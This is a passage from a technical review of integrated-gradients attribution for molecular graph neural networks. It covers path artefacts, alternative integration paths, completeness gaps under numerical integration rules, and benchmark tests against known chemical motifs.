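Pattern 4 is an ester linked through two CH₂ groups to a nitrogen with two ethyl groups. In a molecule that Matuszek and colleagues examine closely, the nitrogen is positively charged and is bonded to a fourth carbon, a methyl group outside the pattern. IG gives this methyl carbon a higher score than two of the atoms in the pattern.

This happens because the network adds up the messages from neighbouring carbons and subtracts a threshold, so a nitrogen with four carbons produces a stronger signal than one with three. The stronger signal would cause errors in later layers, so Matuszek and colleagues built a separate circuit for each case. When the four-carbon detector is active, a large negative weight switches off the three-carbon circuit.

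On real molecules, the network correctly predicts 1 whether or not the methyl group is present. It detects the motif through the four-carbon circuit if the group is there and through the three-carbon circuit if it isn't. But when Matuszek and colleagues gradually scaled the methyl carbon from zero to full strength and left the rest of the molecule intact, the prediction dropped to 0 in between. A partly active four-carbon detector is strong enough to block the three-carbon circuit but too weak to trigger its own.

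On the IG path all the atoms grow together. The four-carbon detector is the unit worked through earlier, which stays at zero until about 91 percent of the path. Its signal then has to pass the thresholds of three more layers before it reaches the readout. The methyl carbon's gradient therefore stays at zero for most of the path, spikes at about 96 percent and peaks at about 98 percent. In this stretch, the methyl is one of four carbons that push the detector up, so it earns credit like the others. (A spike this narrow is also hard to capture with a finite number of steps.)

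The score is correct in that the methyl carbon does raise the network's output along this part of the path, and completeness holds. But it would still mislead a chemist, because removing the methyl group from the finished molecule would leave the prediction at 1.

In Pattern 5, a carbon in a cyclohexane ring outscores an NH₂ group that belongs to the motif. Here the prediction never changes when the ring carbon alone moves from zero to full strength. With everything else at 98 percent, however, the network is close to its decision threshold and the extra carbon helps it across. We can reproduce this with one motif feature m and one irrelevant feature r:

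f = min(1, ReLU(4m + r − 3))

For real inputs, m is 0 or 1 and the output equals m, whatever the value of r. On the straight line, m and r both equal α, and the function is 5α − 3 between α = 0.6 and α = 0.8 and flat elsewhere. Over this stretch of length 0.2, the slope is 4 for m and 1 for r, so their attributions are 0.8 and 0.2. The feature r therefore receives one fifth of the total attribution, even though it doesn't affect the output for any molecule.

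Users can look for such artefacts with little extra work, because the calculation already produces a gradient for every atom at every step. Plotting an atom's contribution against α shows whether its score built up steadily or in a short burst.

### Identical predictions, blurred scores

Matuszek and colleagues used these findings to design a network on which IG does badly. They started with the detector for Pattern 12, an aldehyde group, which needs only one layer and which IG explains perfectly on all 9,999 test molecules. They then built a six-layer version. The first layer detects the parts of the motif and gives an extra signal, which carries almost no information, to every atom that has a neighbour. The next four layers only pass the signals on, and each does so only for atoms that have a neighbour with the extra signal. The last layer puts the parts together.

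In a real molecule every bonded atom has the extra signal, so this requirement is always met and the network recognizes the same molecules as before. Along the path, the extra signals are fractional too, so strengthening an irrelevant neighbour strengthens the signal that passes through it, and IG gives that neighbour a share of the score. IG now ranks the atoms perfectly in only 7.6 percent of the molecules. The average AUC is still 0.97, so most motif atoms stay near the top, but the heatmap spreads onto irrelevant atoms.

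Implementation invariance offers no protection here, because the two networks agree only on whole atoms.

How often this happens in trained networks is unknown. Matuszek and colleagues say their benchmark can prove that a failure exists but not how common it is, and they warn against using it to rank explanation methods. They suspect path artefacts could be stronger in ordinary GNNs, whose messages let through more information from outside the motif than the benchmark's gated messages do. On their fluorine-and-carbonyl detector, which uses standard GINEConv layers, IG produced a perfect ranking for none of 9,999 molecules, and its average AUC was 0.71. But those errors come mainly from the zero oxygen embedding and the uncredited neighbours described earlier, so this result doesn't measure the effect of the path.

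### The case for a straight line

If the points on the straight line are so artificial, a different path might seem better. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score along any path γ(t) from baseline to input as

score of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. On the straight line this speed is constant and the formula reduces to IG. They give two reasons for preferring the line: it is the simplest path, and it preserves symmetry, which means that interchangeable features with equal values at both ends receive equal scores.

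In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021), Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with F = x₁x₂ and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If we draw the path in a unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis, the score of x₁ is the area under the path and the score of x₂ is the area above it, so the scores always add up to 1. Along the curve x₂ = x₁², the scores are 1/3 and 2/3, although the two features play the same role in F. Along the diagonal, both scores are 1/2.

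A path that bends first one way and then the other could also divide the square equally. The proof rules out such a path by choosing a function that is flat except on a stretch where one feature is ahead of the other. Only that stretch affects the scores, and the feature that lags behind gets more credit. A path therefore treats every symmetric function fairly only if the two features stay equal all the way along it.

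Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a gap in this argument. The symmetry condition applies only when two features share the same start value and the same end value, so a path may bend when either value differs between them. Lerma and Lucas give a rule that produces the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) but a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Halfway through, the curve is at (0.25, 0.75), while the straight line would be at (0.5, 1). They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line because of it.

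For most molecular features, the gap makes no difference. With one-hot coding and a baseline of zero, every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. These features therefore share the same start and end values, and symmetry alone forces a straight line. The gap matters only for features that end at different values, such as scaled atomic masses or embedding entries, and for baselines other than zero.

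Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with one more axiom, affine scale invariance, which requires that changing a feature's units leave the scores unchanged. For example, a temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. With this axiom, we can rescale any problem so that each changing feature runs from 0 to 1. Symmetry makes the rescaled path straight, and undoing the rescaling keeps it straight. Among methods that use a path on which no feature reverses direction, IG is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

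Lerma and Lucas also repaired the proof of completeness. The original proof assumed only that the network is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, but some such functions rise from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Completeness holds if the network's output can't change by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input, and if slopes exist at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first of these two conditions.

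These theorems are about dividing credit fairly between features. They don't cover whether the inputs along the path resemble the network's training data, so they can't settle the objection about fractional atoms.

### One feature at a time

One way to avoid fractional atoms is to switch features fully on, one after another. Each feature's score is then the prediction after its switch minus the prediction before it, so the network's behaviour in between does not affect the score. In the example with m and r, r scores 0 and m scores 1 in either order.

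For other functions, the order does matter. In x₁x₂, for example, the feature changed last gets all the credit. The Shapley value, on which the SHAP methods build, restores symmetry by averaging over all possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value satisfies the same axioms as IG if averaging over several paths is allowed.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" raises two objections to the Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order in which features can be switched from their baseline values to their real ones. The first is the amount of computation, because n features have n! orders. The second is that the intermediate inputs mix baseline features with real ones. The paper speculates that some of these mixtures may be so unlike the training data that they distort the scores. On a molecule, the mixtures are graphs in which some atoms are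 complete and others blank. These are no more realistic than the fractional atoms that integrated gradients uses, so the second objection applies to both methods.

In practice, a program samples a limited number of orders, which adds random error. With 100 samples, Matuszek and colleagues obtained perfect rankings for 60 percent of the 100 molecules with Pattern 4, compared with 85 percent for IG. For Pattern 3, the largest motif, sampling ranked 3 of 22 molecules perfectly, while IG ranked all 22 perfectly. More samples improved the results, so the errors come at least partly from the sampling. With only 100 samples, these errors outweighed any benefit from avoiding fractions.

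### Paths that adapt to the model

Researchers who work with images have another reason to change the path, because IG often gives scattered pixels high scores for no visible reason. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, connect this to the way gradients in deep networks fluctuate from one point to the next, almost like white noise. They replace the path with random points around the input and average over them. On 1,000 photographs this gave smoother heatmaps, but completeness holds only loosely. For a one-hot encoded molecule, the random points would also be fractional.

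*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) changes the integration path. In one of the paper's images, the prediction barely changes over the last 70 percent of the straight line, but the gradients remain large. Over that stretch, the contributions cancel when summed across all pixels. A single pixel's contributions need not cancel along the path, because gradients at different points tend to resemble one another, so irrelevant pixels accumulate a score.

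Their path works as follows:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the features that haven't reached their final values, select those with the smallest slopes, ignoring signs. For images, they take the lowest 10 percent.
3. Move only these features toward their final values.
4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until every feature has arrived.

Features therefore change mostly while they have little influence on the output. Completeness still holds because the path has the same endpoints. The user can keep the path from straying too far into unfamiliar inputs by adding anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. With many anchors, the result approaches ordinary IG.

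The method has two drawbacks. Each step depends on the previous gradient, so a program can't process all the steps for one input as a batch. The path also depends on the model, which breaks linearity. If a chemist averages the predictions of five networks, the guided scores for that average generally differ from the average of the five networks' scores.

Kapishnikov and colleagues report better results than competing methods in nearly all their experiments, but they tested only on images. The small example with m and r shows that the advantage may not hold for other data. At first both slopes are zero, so by the formal definition both features move together until they reach 0.6. Then r has the smaller slope and moves alone from 0.6 to 1, which raises the output from 0 to 0.4. Finally m moves and adds the remaining 0.6.

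| Path | Score of m | Score of r |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One feature at a time, either order | 1 | 0 |
| Guided | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The guided path doubles the share of the attribution that goes to the irrelevant feature, r. It moves r first because r has the smaller slope, but it does this right at the decision threshold, where r has an effect it would not have in a real molecule.

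Simpson and colleagues describe two further variants. Manifold IG assumes that realistic inputs lie on a curved surface within the space of all possible inputs, and follows the shortest route along that surface. Discretised IG, designed for language models, follows a bent path through the space of word embeddings. Both are meant to keep the path close to real data, which is harder with one-hot atoms because no real atom lies between carbon and nitrogen. Both would first need a continuous representation of molecules.

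### Walking along the graph

Simpson and colleagues propose a more radical change in graph-based integrated gradients. Their path leads from one node of the graph to another along the edges. To explain the prediction for node x, it starts at a node b as far from x as possible and follows every shortest path between them. If several nodes are equally far away, a formula based on the number of neighbours along the paths selects one. The score of feature j is

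GB-IGⱼ = Σ_γ (1/|γ|) × Σᵢ [X(γᵢ₊₁) − X(γᵢ)]ⱼ × ∂F(X(γᵢ), A)/∂xⱼ

Here γ is one of the shortest paths, |γ| is its number of edges, X(γᵢ) is the feature vector of its i-th node, and A is the table of connections. At each hop, the method multiplies the change in the feature by the slope at the node where the hop begins. Every feature vector belongs to an actual node, so there are no fractional features.

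The method doesn't satisfy ordinary completeness, since several paths may contribute. Simpson and colleagues claim path-wise completeness instead, meaning that the scores add up to F(x) − F(b) multiplied by the number of paths. Their proof doesn't match their formula in two respects.

First, it leaves out the factor 1/|γ|. Two opposite nodes in a six-membered ring are joined by two shortest paths of three edges each. If the model is linear in a node's features and its predictions for the two nodes differ by 0.6, the scores sum to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 according to the proof. But according to the formula, each path contributes 0.6/3 = 0.2, for a total of 0.4.

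Second, the proof replaces the sum over hops with a continuous integral. Each hop is a large step, and a single slope can't capture how a curved function changes across it. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope at 0 is 1, so a hop from 0 to 2 gives 1 × 2 = 2, although the output rises by only 1. Simpson and colleagues value such axioms because users can check an implementation against them, but a program that follows their formula exactly would fail this check.

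The tests involved classifying individual nodes in four artificial datasets, where a known motif, a "house" or a circle, determines the correct class. In two of the datasets, connected nodes tend to be alike (homophily +1), and in the other two they tend to differ (−1). Fidelity is the average drop in the prediction when the features of the highest-scoring nodes are set to zero, so a negative value means the prediction rose. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between these nodes and the true motif, from 0 to 1.

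| Motif and homophily | Fidelity, IG from zero | Fidelity, IG from random values | Fidelity, graph-based | Jaccard, IG from zero | Jaccard, graph-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, +1 | −0.055 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.105 |
| House, −1 | −0.040 | 0.027 | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Circle, +1 | −0.038 | 0.019 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.215 |
| Circle, −1 | −0.177 | −0.061 | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.229 |

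IG with a zero baseline had negative fidelity on all four datasets, and the nodes it selected hardly overlapped with the motif. The graph-based method did better on both measures, although its overlap of 0.10 to 0.23 was still low.

The methods differ in their baselines as well as their paths. The third column shows ordinary IG with a baseline drawn at random from the range of each feature. It still follows a straight line, but its fidelity in the first dataset almost equals that of the graph-based method, so part of zero-baseline IG's poor performance comes from its baseline. The overlap with the motif is better evidence for the new path, because the random baseline reached at most 0.06. The choice of nodes also adds some uncertainty. Simpson and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, count nodes above 0.8 as important, and leave the search for a better threshold to future work.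 Their formula gives one score per feature, and they don't explain how to get a score per node from it.

The correct explanations are unknown for the three citation networks. The graph-based method had the highest fidelity on two of them. On the third, IG with a baseline of random noise around the input scored slightly higher, at 0.0079 against 0.0067.

None of these tests involved molecules, and the method doesn't transfer to them directly. It explains why the predictions for two nodes differ, but a network that predicts a molecule's solubility produces a single number for the whole graph, so there are no atom-level predictions to compare.

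## How closely do the scores add up when the integral is a finite sum?

Completeness holds exactly for the integral in the IG formula, but scores computed with a finite number of steps usually add up to a little more or less than the difference between the model's predictions for the molecule and the baseline. Measuring the discrepancy takes only those two further predictions.

### When the total is exact

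Completeness holds if g(α), the prediction at position α on the path, is continuous and has a finite number of smooth pieces. Because the pieces join up, the changes over them add up to g(1) − g(0).

ReLU networks normally meet this condition. A ReLU's slope changes abruptly at its threshold, but its output approaches zero from both sides, so the prediction doesn't jump. A maximum readout is also continuous, because when atom B overtakes atom A as the highest, their values are equal at the moment of the change. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show this algebraically by writing max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y, which expresses a maximum using only ReLUs and sums.

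The exception, as before, is a tie that lasts along the entire path. The scores then add up correctly whether the software gives the whole slope to one of the tied inputs or half to each, so checking the total won't reveal that the split is arbitrary.

Hard selection of atoms can break completeness. Some GNNs shrink the graph between layers by keeping only the atoms with the highest learned scores. When one atom displaces another, their scores are equal but the rest of their vectors may differ, so the prediction can jump. Suppose a network keeps atom A up to α = 0.5 and predicts 0.2α, then keeps atom B instead and predicts 0.8α. The prediction ends at 0.8, but the average slope is only 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The missing 0.3 is the jump from 0.1 to 0.4 at α = 0.5, which the gradients don't include, so adding more steps won't recover it.

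Dropout causes a different problem because it sets a random selection of the network's internal values to zero on each pass. If it stays on, each step computes its gradient on a different network. With many steps, the total approaches an average over all these networks, while the two predictions in the check each come from a single random draw. Batch normalization can also interfere. In training mode, it standardizes each copy of the molecule with averages over the whole batch, so the copies at different steps affect one another's gradients. Switching the network to evaluation mode fixes both problems.

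### The completeness gap

The completeness gap is the absolute difference between the sum of the computed scores and the difference in predictions:

gap = |Σᵢ scoreᵢ − (F(x) − F(x′))|

If the predictions for the molecule and the baseline are 0.9 and 0.2 and the scores sum to 0.68, the gap is 0.02.

Feng and colleagues prove that for smooth models this gap equals the error of the numerical integration. By the same chain rule that proves completeness, the scores from the usual formula with m steps sum to the average of g′, the slope of the prediction along the path:

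(1/m) × Σₖ g′(k/m), for k = 1, …, m

The exact total is the area under the curve g′ from 0 to 1. The gap measures how accurately the program computed this one area, however many atoms the molecule has. The same algebra works for a ReLU network if completeness holds for its exact integral.

Users often divide the gap by the size of F(x) − F(x′) to get a percentage. The percentage is misleading when the two predictions are almost equal, because a gap of 0.01 is 2 percent of a difference of 0.5 but 100 percent of a difference of 0.01.

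### Five rules for the sum

Most integration rules divide the path into m equal intervals and estimate the area over each one. The left rule treats the slope as constant over each interval and uses its value at the start. The right rule uses the value at the end, and the midpoint rule uses the value in the middle. The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017 is a right rule. The trapezoid rule averages the slopes at the two ends, so its result is the average of the left and right rules, and it needs m + 1 gradients instead of m.

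The Gauss-Legendre rule uses m points, spaced more closely near both ends of the path, and gives each point its own weight. These positions and weights make the result exact whenever the slope is a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or lower.

A single message in the hand-built networks of Matuszek and colleagues shows how the rules compare on a smooth function. When its three factors rise together from 0 to 1, the message equals α³ and its slope is 3α², so the exact integral is 1.

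| Rule | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.855 | 0.98505 |
| Right | 1.155 | 1.01505 |
| Midpoint | 0.9975 | 0.999975 |
| Trapezoid | 1.005 | 1.00005 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1 | 1 |

Using ten times as many steps cuts the error of the left and right rules about tenfold. The slope rises throughout, so the right rule uses the highest value in each interval and overestimates the area. Its error is roughly (g′(1) − g′(0))/(2m), which is 0.15 for 10 steps. The same increase in steps cuts the midpoint and trapezoid errors a hundredfold. The midpoint rule overestimates the first half of each interval and underestimates the second half by nearly the same amount. The trapezoid rule averages the left and right rules, whose errors nearly cancel. Gauss-Legendre needs only two points here because two points give the exact integral of any polynomial slope up to degree 3.

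*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026), which applies path methods to genetic data, gives a general limit for the right rule:

error ≤ L‖Δ‖²/(2m)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance between the two ends of the path, and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. For the single message, the slope 3α² changes at a rate of at most 6, so the error is at most 6/(2m), or 0.3 with 10 steps. The actual error is about half that. The bound applies only if the gradient never jumps, so it doesn't cover a path that crosses a ReLU's kink.

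Feng and colleagues avoid kinks by redesigning the network. Their GNN, PolyGIN, replaces each ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned number, and replaces the usual normalization with simple scaling. Each block can at most double the degree of the polynomial. After four blocks, the output has degree at most 16, so its slope has degree at most 15. Eight Gauss-Legendre points integrate such a slope exactly, since 2 × 8 − 1 = 15. In their tests with eight points, the gap fell to the level of rounding error.

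The redesign had little effect on accuracy. PolyGIN classified 84.3 percent of molecules correctly on the BACE enzyme data, compared with 83.6 percent for a similar ReLU network, and 81.0 percent compared with 81.8 percent on a dataset of mutagenic compounds. However, the guarantee doesn't apply to networks with ReLUs or batch normalization, or to explanations of a probability instead of the score it is computed from. It therefore doesn't cover most trained GNNs that a chemist might want to explain.

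### A kink near the end of the path

In a ReLU network, kinks partway along the path come from biases, because a bias sets a threshold that the signal may cross only after a certain distance. Feng and colleagues cite a theorem by Robin Hesse and colleagues that, in networks without biases, scaling the input by α scales the output by α. With a baseline of zero, the slope of such a network is the same at every point of the path, so a single step gives the exact scores.

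The four-carbon nitrogen, with atoms and bonds scaled together, outputs ReLU(4α³ − 3). At the kink, α ≈ 0.909, its slope jumps from zero to about 9.9, and then rises as 12α² until it reaches 12 at the end. All of the credit comes from the last 9.1 percent of the path. The exact total is 1, but the five rules give these results:

| Rule | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 256 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
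| Left | 0 | 0.867 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| Right | 1.200 | 1.107 | 1.095 | 1.027 |
| Midpoint | 1.083 | 1.084 | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| Trapezoid | 0.600 | 0.987 | 1.035 | 1.004 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1.169 | 1.067 | 0.964 | 1.003 |

With 10 steps, the left rule evaluates the slope only up to α = 0.9 and misses the unit's activity entirely. The right rule includes one point where the unit is active, α = 1. The slope there is 12 and the point has a weight of one tenth, so the result is 1.2.

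The error shrinks slowly and unevenly as steps are added, because each rule counts a whole number of steps in the active stretch. At 50 steps, the stretch is 4.6 steps long and the right-endpoint rule counts 5. At 100 steps, it is 9.1 steps long and the rule counts 10, so doubling the number of steps barely improves the result. The midpoint rule counts 9 at 100 steps and comes much closer. At 256 steps, the stretch is 23.4 steps long and the midpoint rule counts 23, which gives a slightly worse result than at 100.

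For every rule, the error from a kink is proportional to the jump in slope and the interval width, so it shrinks only as 1/m. The midpoint and trapezoid rules therefore lose the advantage they had on the smooth message, although their worst-case error is still about half that of the right rule. On this unit, the right rule can overshoot by up to about 11/m, so it needs roughly 220 steps to guarantee an error below 5 percent, while the midpoint rule needs about 100. The eight Gauss-Legendre points that are exact for a four-block PolyGIN give 0.58 here because only one of them lies beyond the kink.

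An ordinary GNN contains thousands of ReLUs that switch on and off at different points. If each jump is small, many of the errors will cancel and the total will converge more smoothly than for this unit. Detectors with sharp thresholds are harder, especially if several act one after another.

### Putting the steps where they matter

For the nitrogen unit, the slope is zero along nine tenths of the path, so most evenly spaced steps add nothing to the sum. Moving the steps along the same straight line changes the numerical error but not the integral. If we split the path at the kink, two Gauss-Legendre points on the part with nonzero slope give a total of exactly 1, because the slope there is quadratic.

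*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) turns this idea into a method. It estimates the error of the left rule as half the sum, over all intervals, of the rate at which the slope changes times the square of the interval's width:

error ≈ ½ × Σᵢ |g″(αᵢ)| × (αᵢ₊₁ − αᵢ)²

The method then chooses the positions that minimize this estimate, which makes intervals narrow where the slope changes quickly and wide where it is steady. Such a formula handles kinks poorly, because the slope's rate of change is zero on the flat side, right up to the point where the slope jumps.

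Concentrating the steps in the region where the output changes most may help regular IG only modestly. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) tried this on image networks. It helped a modified version of IG that gives extra weight to that region, but had only a minor effect on regular IG.

### Step counts in use

Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check that the scores approximately add up and to increase the number of steps if they don't. Work on molecules has mostly stayed within their range of 20 to 300 steps. Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, defaults to 50 Gauss-Legendre points. The next table shows what some common choices would give for the nitrogen unit. Every row except Captum's uses the right-endpoint rule.

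| User | Steps | Total for the nitrogen unit (exact: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Captum's default | 50 | 1.067 |
| McCloskey and colleagues | 90 | 1.097 |
| Kojima and colleagues, kGCN's default | 100 | 1.095 |
| Ji | 256 | 1.027 |

Matuszek and colleagues ran IG with Captum's default settings, which suit their networks fairly well because Gauss-Legendre points are denser near the end of the path. The irrelevant methyl carbon in Pattern 4 receives its attribution in the last 4 percent of the path, where Gauss-Legendre places six of the 50 points and the midpoint rule would place only two.

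Ji found that using more steps reduced the gap for IG but increased the running time in GNNs that predict drug properties. Ji settled on 256 steps, at which IG took more than twice as long as every other method compared except WISP. The average gap was 0.08 for aqueous solubility, 0.23 for logD (a measure of how a compound divides between octanol and water) and 0.57 for kinetic solubility, all on logarithmic scales.

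The gap for logD is more than half the network's average prediction error of 0.40. For aqueous solubility the comparison is more favourable, at 0.08 against 0.44. The kinetic solubility gap of 0.57 is surprisingly high for 256 steps. If the slope changed smoothly and the calculation used the right-endpoint rule, a gap that large would require the slopes at the two ends of the path to differ by about 290. The path may therefore contain very steep stretches, perhaps near the all-zero baseline, where training does little to constrain the network. More steps reduced the gap, which supports this explanation, but there could also be an error that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

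Networks for other data can be much easier to integrate. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides an image network's output among 16,384 routes through the network. On 1,012 images, the overall gap was below 1 percent of the change in output even at eight steps, the fewest tested. The ranking of the routes needed more steps to settle. At 64 steps, the top routes overlapped by more than 90 percent with those at 512 steps for the vast majority of images. So the total can be accurate before the individual shares are, and a good step count for one kind of network is a poor guide to the count another kind needs.

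### Choosing the number of steps for a molecule

No fixed number is safe for every molecule, because kinks occur at different positions in different molecules. The gap provides a check for each one:

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode and compute F(x) and F(x′) directly, using the same output that the scores will explain.
2. Set a tolerance. Five percent of the difference in predictions is a reasonable start, but the tolerance should also be well below the smallest difference between atom scores that the user wants to interpret.
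3. Calculate the scores with 50 steps, preferably with the midpoint or Gauss-Legendre rule. Add up the signed scores of every feature that changes along the path and compute the gap.
4. Double the number of steps and repeat. Accept the result when the gap is within the tolerance at two successive step counts and no atom's score has changed by more than the tolerance.
5. If the gap is still too large at several hundred steps, find out where it arises. The forward passes already give the prediction at every step, so the actual change over each interval can be compared with the change that the slopes imply.
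6. Report the gap, the number of steps and the baseline prediction along with the heatmap.

Step 4 requires two successive step counts because a gap can be small by chance. For the nitrogen unit, the trapezoid rule has a gap of 0.013 at 50 steps but 0.035 at 100. Step 5 works well on the same unit. With 10 steps, the prediction rises from 0 to 1 over the last interval, but the right rule assigns that interval 1.2, so the whole gap comes from that interval.

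The procedure usually takes little computing time. Running 50, 100 and 200 steps requires 350 gradients in total, which would take between 4 and 18 seconds per molecule at the speed Kojima and colleagues reported in 2020. For a screen of a million compounds, a chemist could run the full procedure on a sample, then score the rest with the highest step count that the sample required and recheck any molecule with a large gap.

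### Gaps that more steps won't close

A large gap may arise even when the scores are accurate, because the user left some of them out, changed them before adding them up, or compared their sum with the wrong number. The examples below use exact scores, except in the last row.

| Mistake | Example | Sum of scores | Compared with | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping bond scores | Four-carbon nitrogen | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
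| Hiding scores below 0.1 | Four-carbon nitrogen | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Taking absolute values | Toy network for ethanol | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Forgetting the baseline prediction | Butane | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Comparing probability scores with a logit | Probability of 0.97 | 0.47 | 3.48 | 3.01 |
| Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 | Nitrogen, right rule, 10 steps | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Leaving out the bond scores removes a third of the nitrogen unit's total, no matter how many steps the calculation uses. Sums of absolute values, which Matuszek and colleagues use to rank atoms, are also unsuitable for checking completeness.

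A threshold has a similar effect. Each carbon and each bond scores about 0.083, so a heatmap that hides scores below 0.1 would show only the nitrogen.

In the butane example, the apparent gap of 1.0 is the prediction for the skeleton. This mistake is easy to miss if the first few skeletons tested have baseline predictions near zero.

Confusing probabilities with logits can produce much larger gaps. A logit, log(p/(1 − p)), is the score that a sigmoid turns into a probability p. McCloskey and colleagues explain probabilities, and their baseline prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0. For one of their molecules, the network predicts a probability of 0.97, or a logit of 3.48. The scores should add up to 0.47 if they explain the probability and to 3.48 if they explain the logit. The two sets of scores generally aren't proportional. Because the sigmoid flattens as the prediction moves away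 from 0.5, the probability scores give more weight to slopes near the start of the path, and atoms that affect the prediction later receive a smaller share of the total than they would with logits.

McCloskey and colleagues rescale the scores to sum to 1. This is misleading because rescaled scores sum to 1 even when the integral is approximated with a single step, which hides any gap between the original sum and the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline. It is better to check that gap before rescaling.

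Increasing the number of steps usually distinguishes an integration error, which eventually shrinks toward zero, from a bookkeeping error, which settles at some other value. With the right rule and 10 steps, the nitrogen unit's scores add up to 1.2 with the bonds and 0.8 without them, so the gap is 0.2 either way. At 256 steps, the gap is 0.03 with the bonds but 0.32 without them.

### A correct total and a correct split

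A molecule with 20 atoms has 20 scores but only one gap, so errors that cancel don't show up in the gap. Suppose a network has two copies of the nitrogen unit, each on a different nitrogen, and predicts the first output minus the second. With the right rule and 10 steps, the scores around the first nitrogen add up to 1.2 and those around the second to −1.2. The gap is zero, although both sums are 20 percent too large in magnitude. Comparing the individual scores at two step counts would reveal this error.

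Adding steps does not help when the exact integral gives the wrong feature a share of the total. In the earlier example with m and r, the irrelevant feature r keeps its fifth of the total even when the gap is zero. *IDGI* (2023) makes a related distinction for images between numerical inaccuracy and the noise that each step of the sum adds to the explanation. A small gap also does not show that the path passes through realistic inputs. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* points out that the limit on the error depends on how smooth the model is along the path. A network can be smooth even at inputs with fractional atoms, which real molecules do not have.

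A noticeable gap doesn't necessarily distort the relative scores. In the nitrogen unit, all nine slopes rise and fall together along the path. With 10 steps of the right rule, every score is 20 percent too high, but the nitrogen still has exactly four times the score of each carbon. Feng and colleagues found something similar in trained PolyGIN models. They tested how much the predictions changed when they masked the highest-scoring nodes or kept only those, and exact integration performed almost identically to ordinary IG with 50 points on the same models. They also caution that exact integration doesn't guarantee agreement with a known correct explanation.

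## Does the method find the right atoms when the answer is known?

To test whether IG finds the right atoms, researchers invent a rule, such as "the molecule contains a benzene ring", and use a program to label thousands of real molecules according to it. They train a network on these labels and check whether the atoms with the highest scores are the ones the rule refers to. This check is seldom possible with laboratory data, because measurements contain errors and chemists rarely know exactly which atoms cause an effect.

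### The attribution AUC

McCloskey and colleagues introduced the attribution AUC for this purpose. It compares every atom of the known motif with every other atom in the molecule:

attribution AUC = (pairs in which the motif atom scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of a motif atom and another atom)

Take butanone, CH₃–CO–CH₂–CH₃, and suppose that the rule asks for a carbonyl group.

| Atom | In the carbonyl group? | Score |
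|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Yes | 0.30 |
| Carbonyl carbon | Yes | 0.10 |
| CH₂ carbon | No | 0.15 |
| CH₃ carbon next to the carbonyl | No | 0.05 |
| CH₃ carbon at the far end | No | 0.02 |

Pairing each of the two motif atoms with each of the three others gives six pairs. The oxygen scores higher than all three other atoms. The carbonyl carbon scores higher than two of them but lower than the CH₂ carbon, so the attribution AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ranking both motif atoms last would give an AUC of 0, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. The model AUC applies the same calculation to the network's predictions, with positive and negative molecules in place of motif and other atoms.

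Some rules forbid a group, as in "no primary amine" (NH₂). The atoms of a forbidden group should have the lowest scores, so McCloskey and colleagues reverse all the signs before calculating the AUC. If a rule requires some groups and forbids others, they average the two results.

A molecule with two benzene rings poses another problem, because the network could rely on either ring or on both. McCloskey and colleagues calculate the AUC for every acceptable answer and keep the highest value. This is fair to the method but raises the AUC expected by chance. In a large molecule with two fluorine atoms, random atom scores would give an average AUC of about 0.67 instead of 0.5, because only the higher-scoring fluorine counts.

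### Sixteen fragment rules

McCloskey and colleagues built 16 rules from ten chemical groups, with up to four groups per rule. Each dataset is balanced over every combination of present and absent groups, so a network can't learn the rule "fluorine and carbonyl" by detecting only one of them. The balancing doesn't cover groups outside the rule, so another fragment may still be more common among the positives.

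They trained two architectures on each rule: the graph convolution network from *Molecular Graph Convolutions* and the message-passing network of Gilmer and colleagues. They computed the explanations against the zero-feature baseline, on which the networks had been trained to give a neutral prediction. Although the model AUC was close to 1 for nearly every rule, the attribution AUC varied widely.

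Both networks reached an attribution AUC of 1.00 for naphthalene (two fused benzene rings) and at least 0.97 for the other single-group rules. For "primary amine and ether and phenyl", the graph convolution network scored 0.70 and the message-passing network 0.60. An ether is an oxygen between two carbons, and a phenyl group is a benzene ring attached at one point. Averaged over both networks, the attribution AUC was 0.99 for rules with one group, about 0.8 for two or three groups, and 0.69 for four.

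### A shortcut or a bad explanation?

A low attribution AUC may mean that the explanation method failed or that it correctly revealed a shortcut in the network. A high AUC can be misleading too, if a poor method happens to highlight the motif in a network that uses something else.

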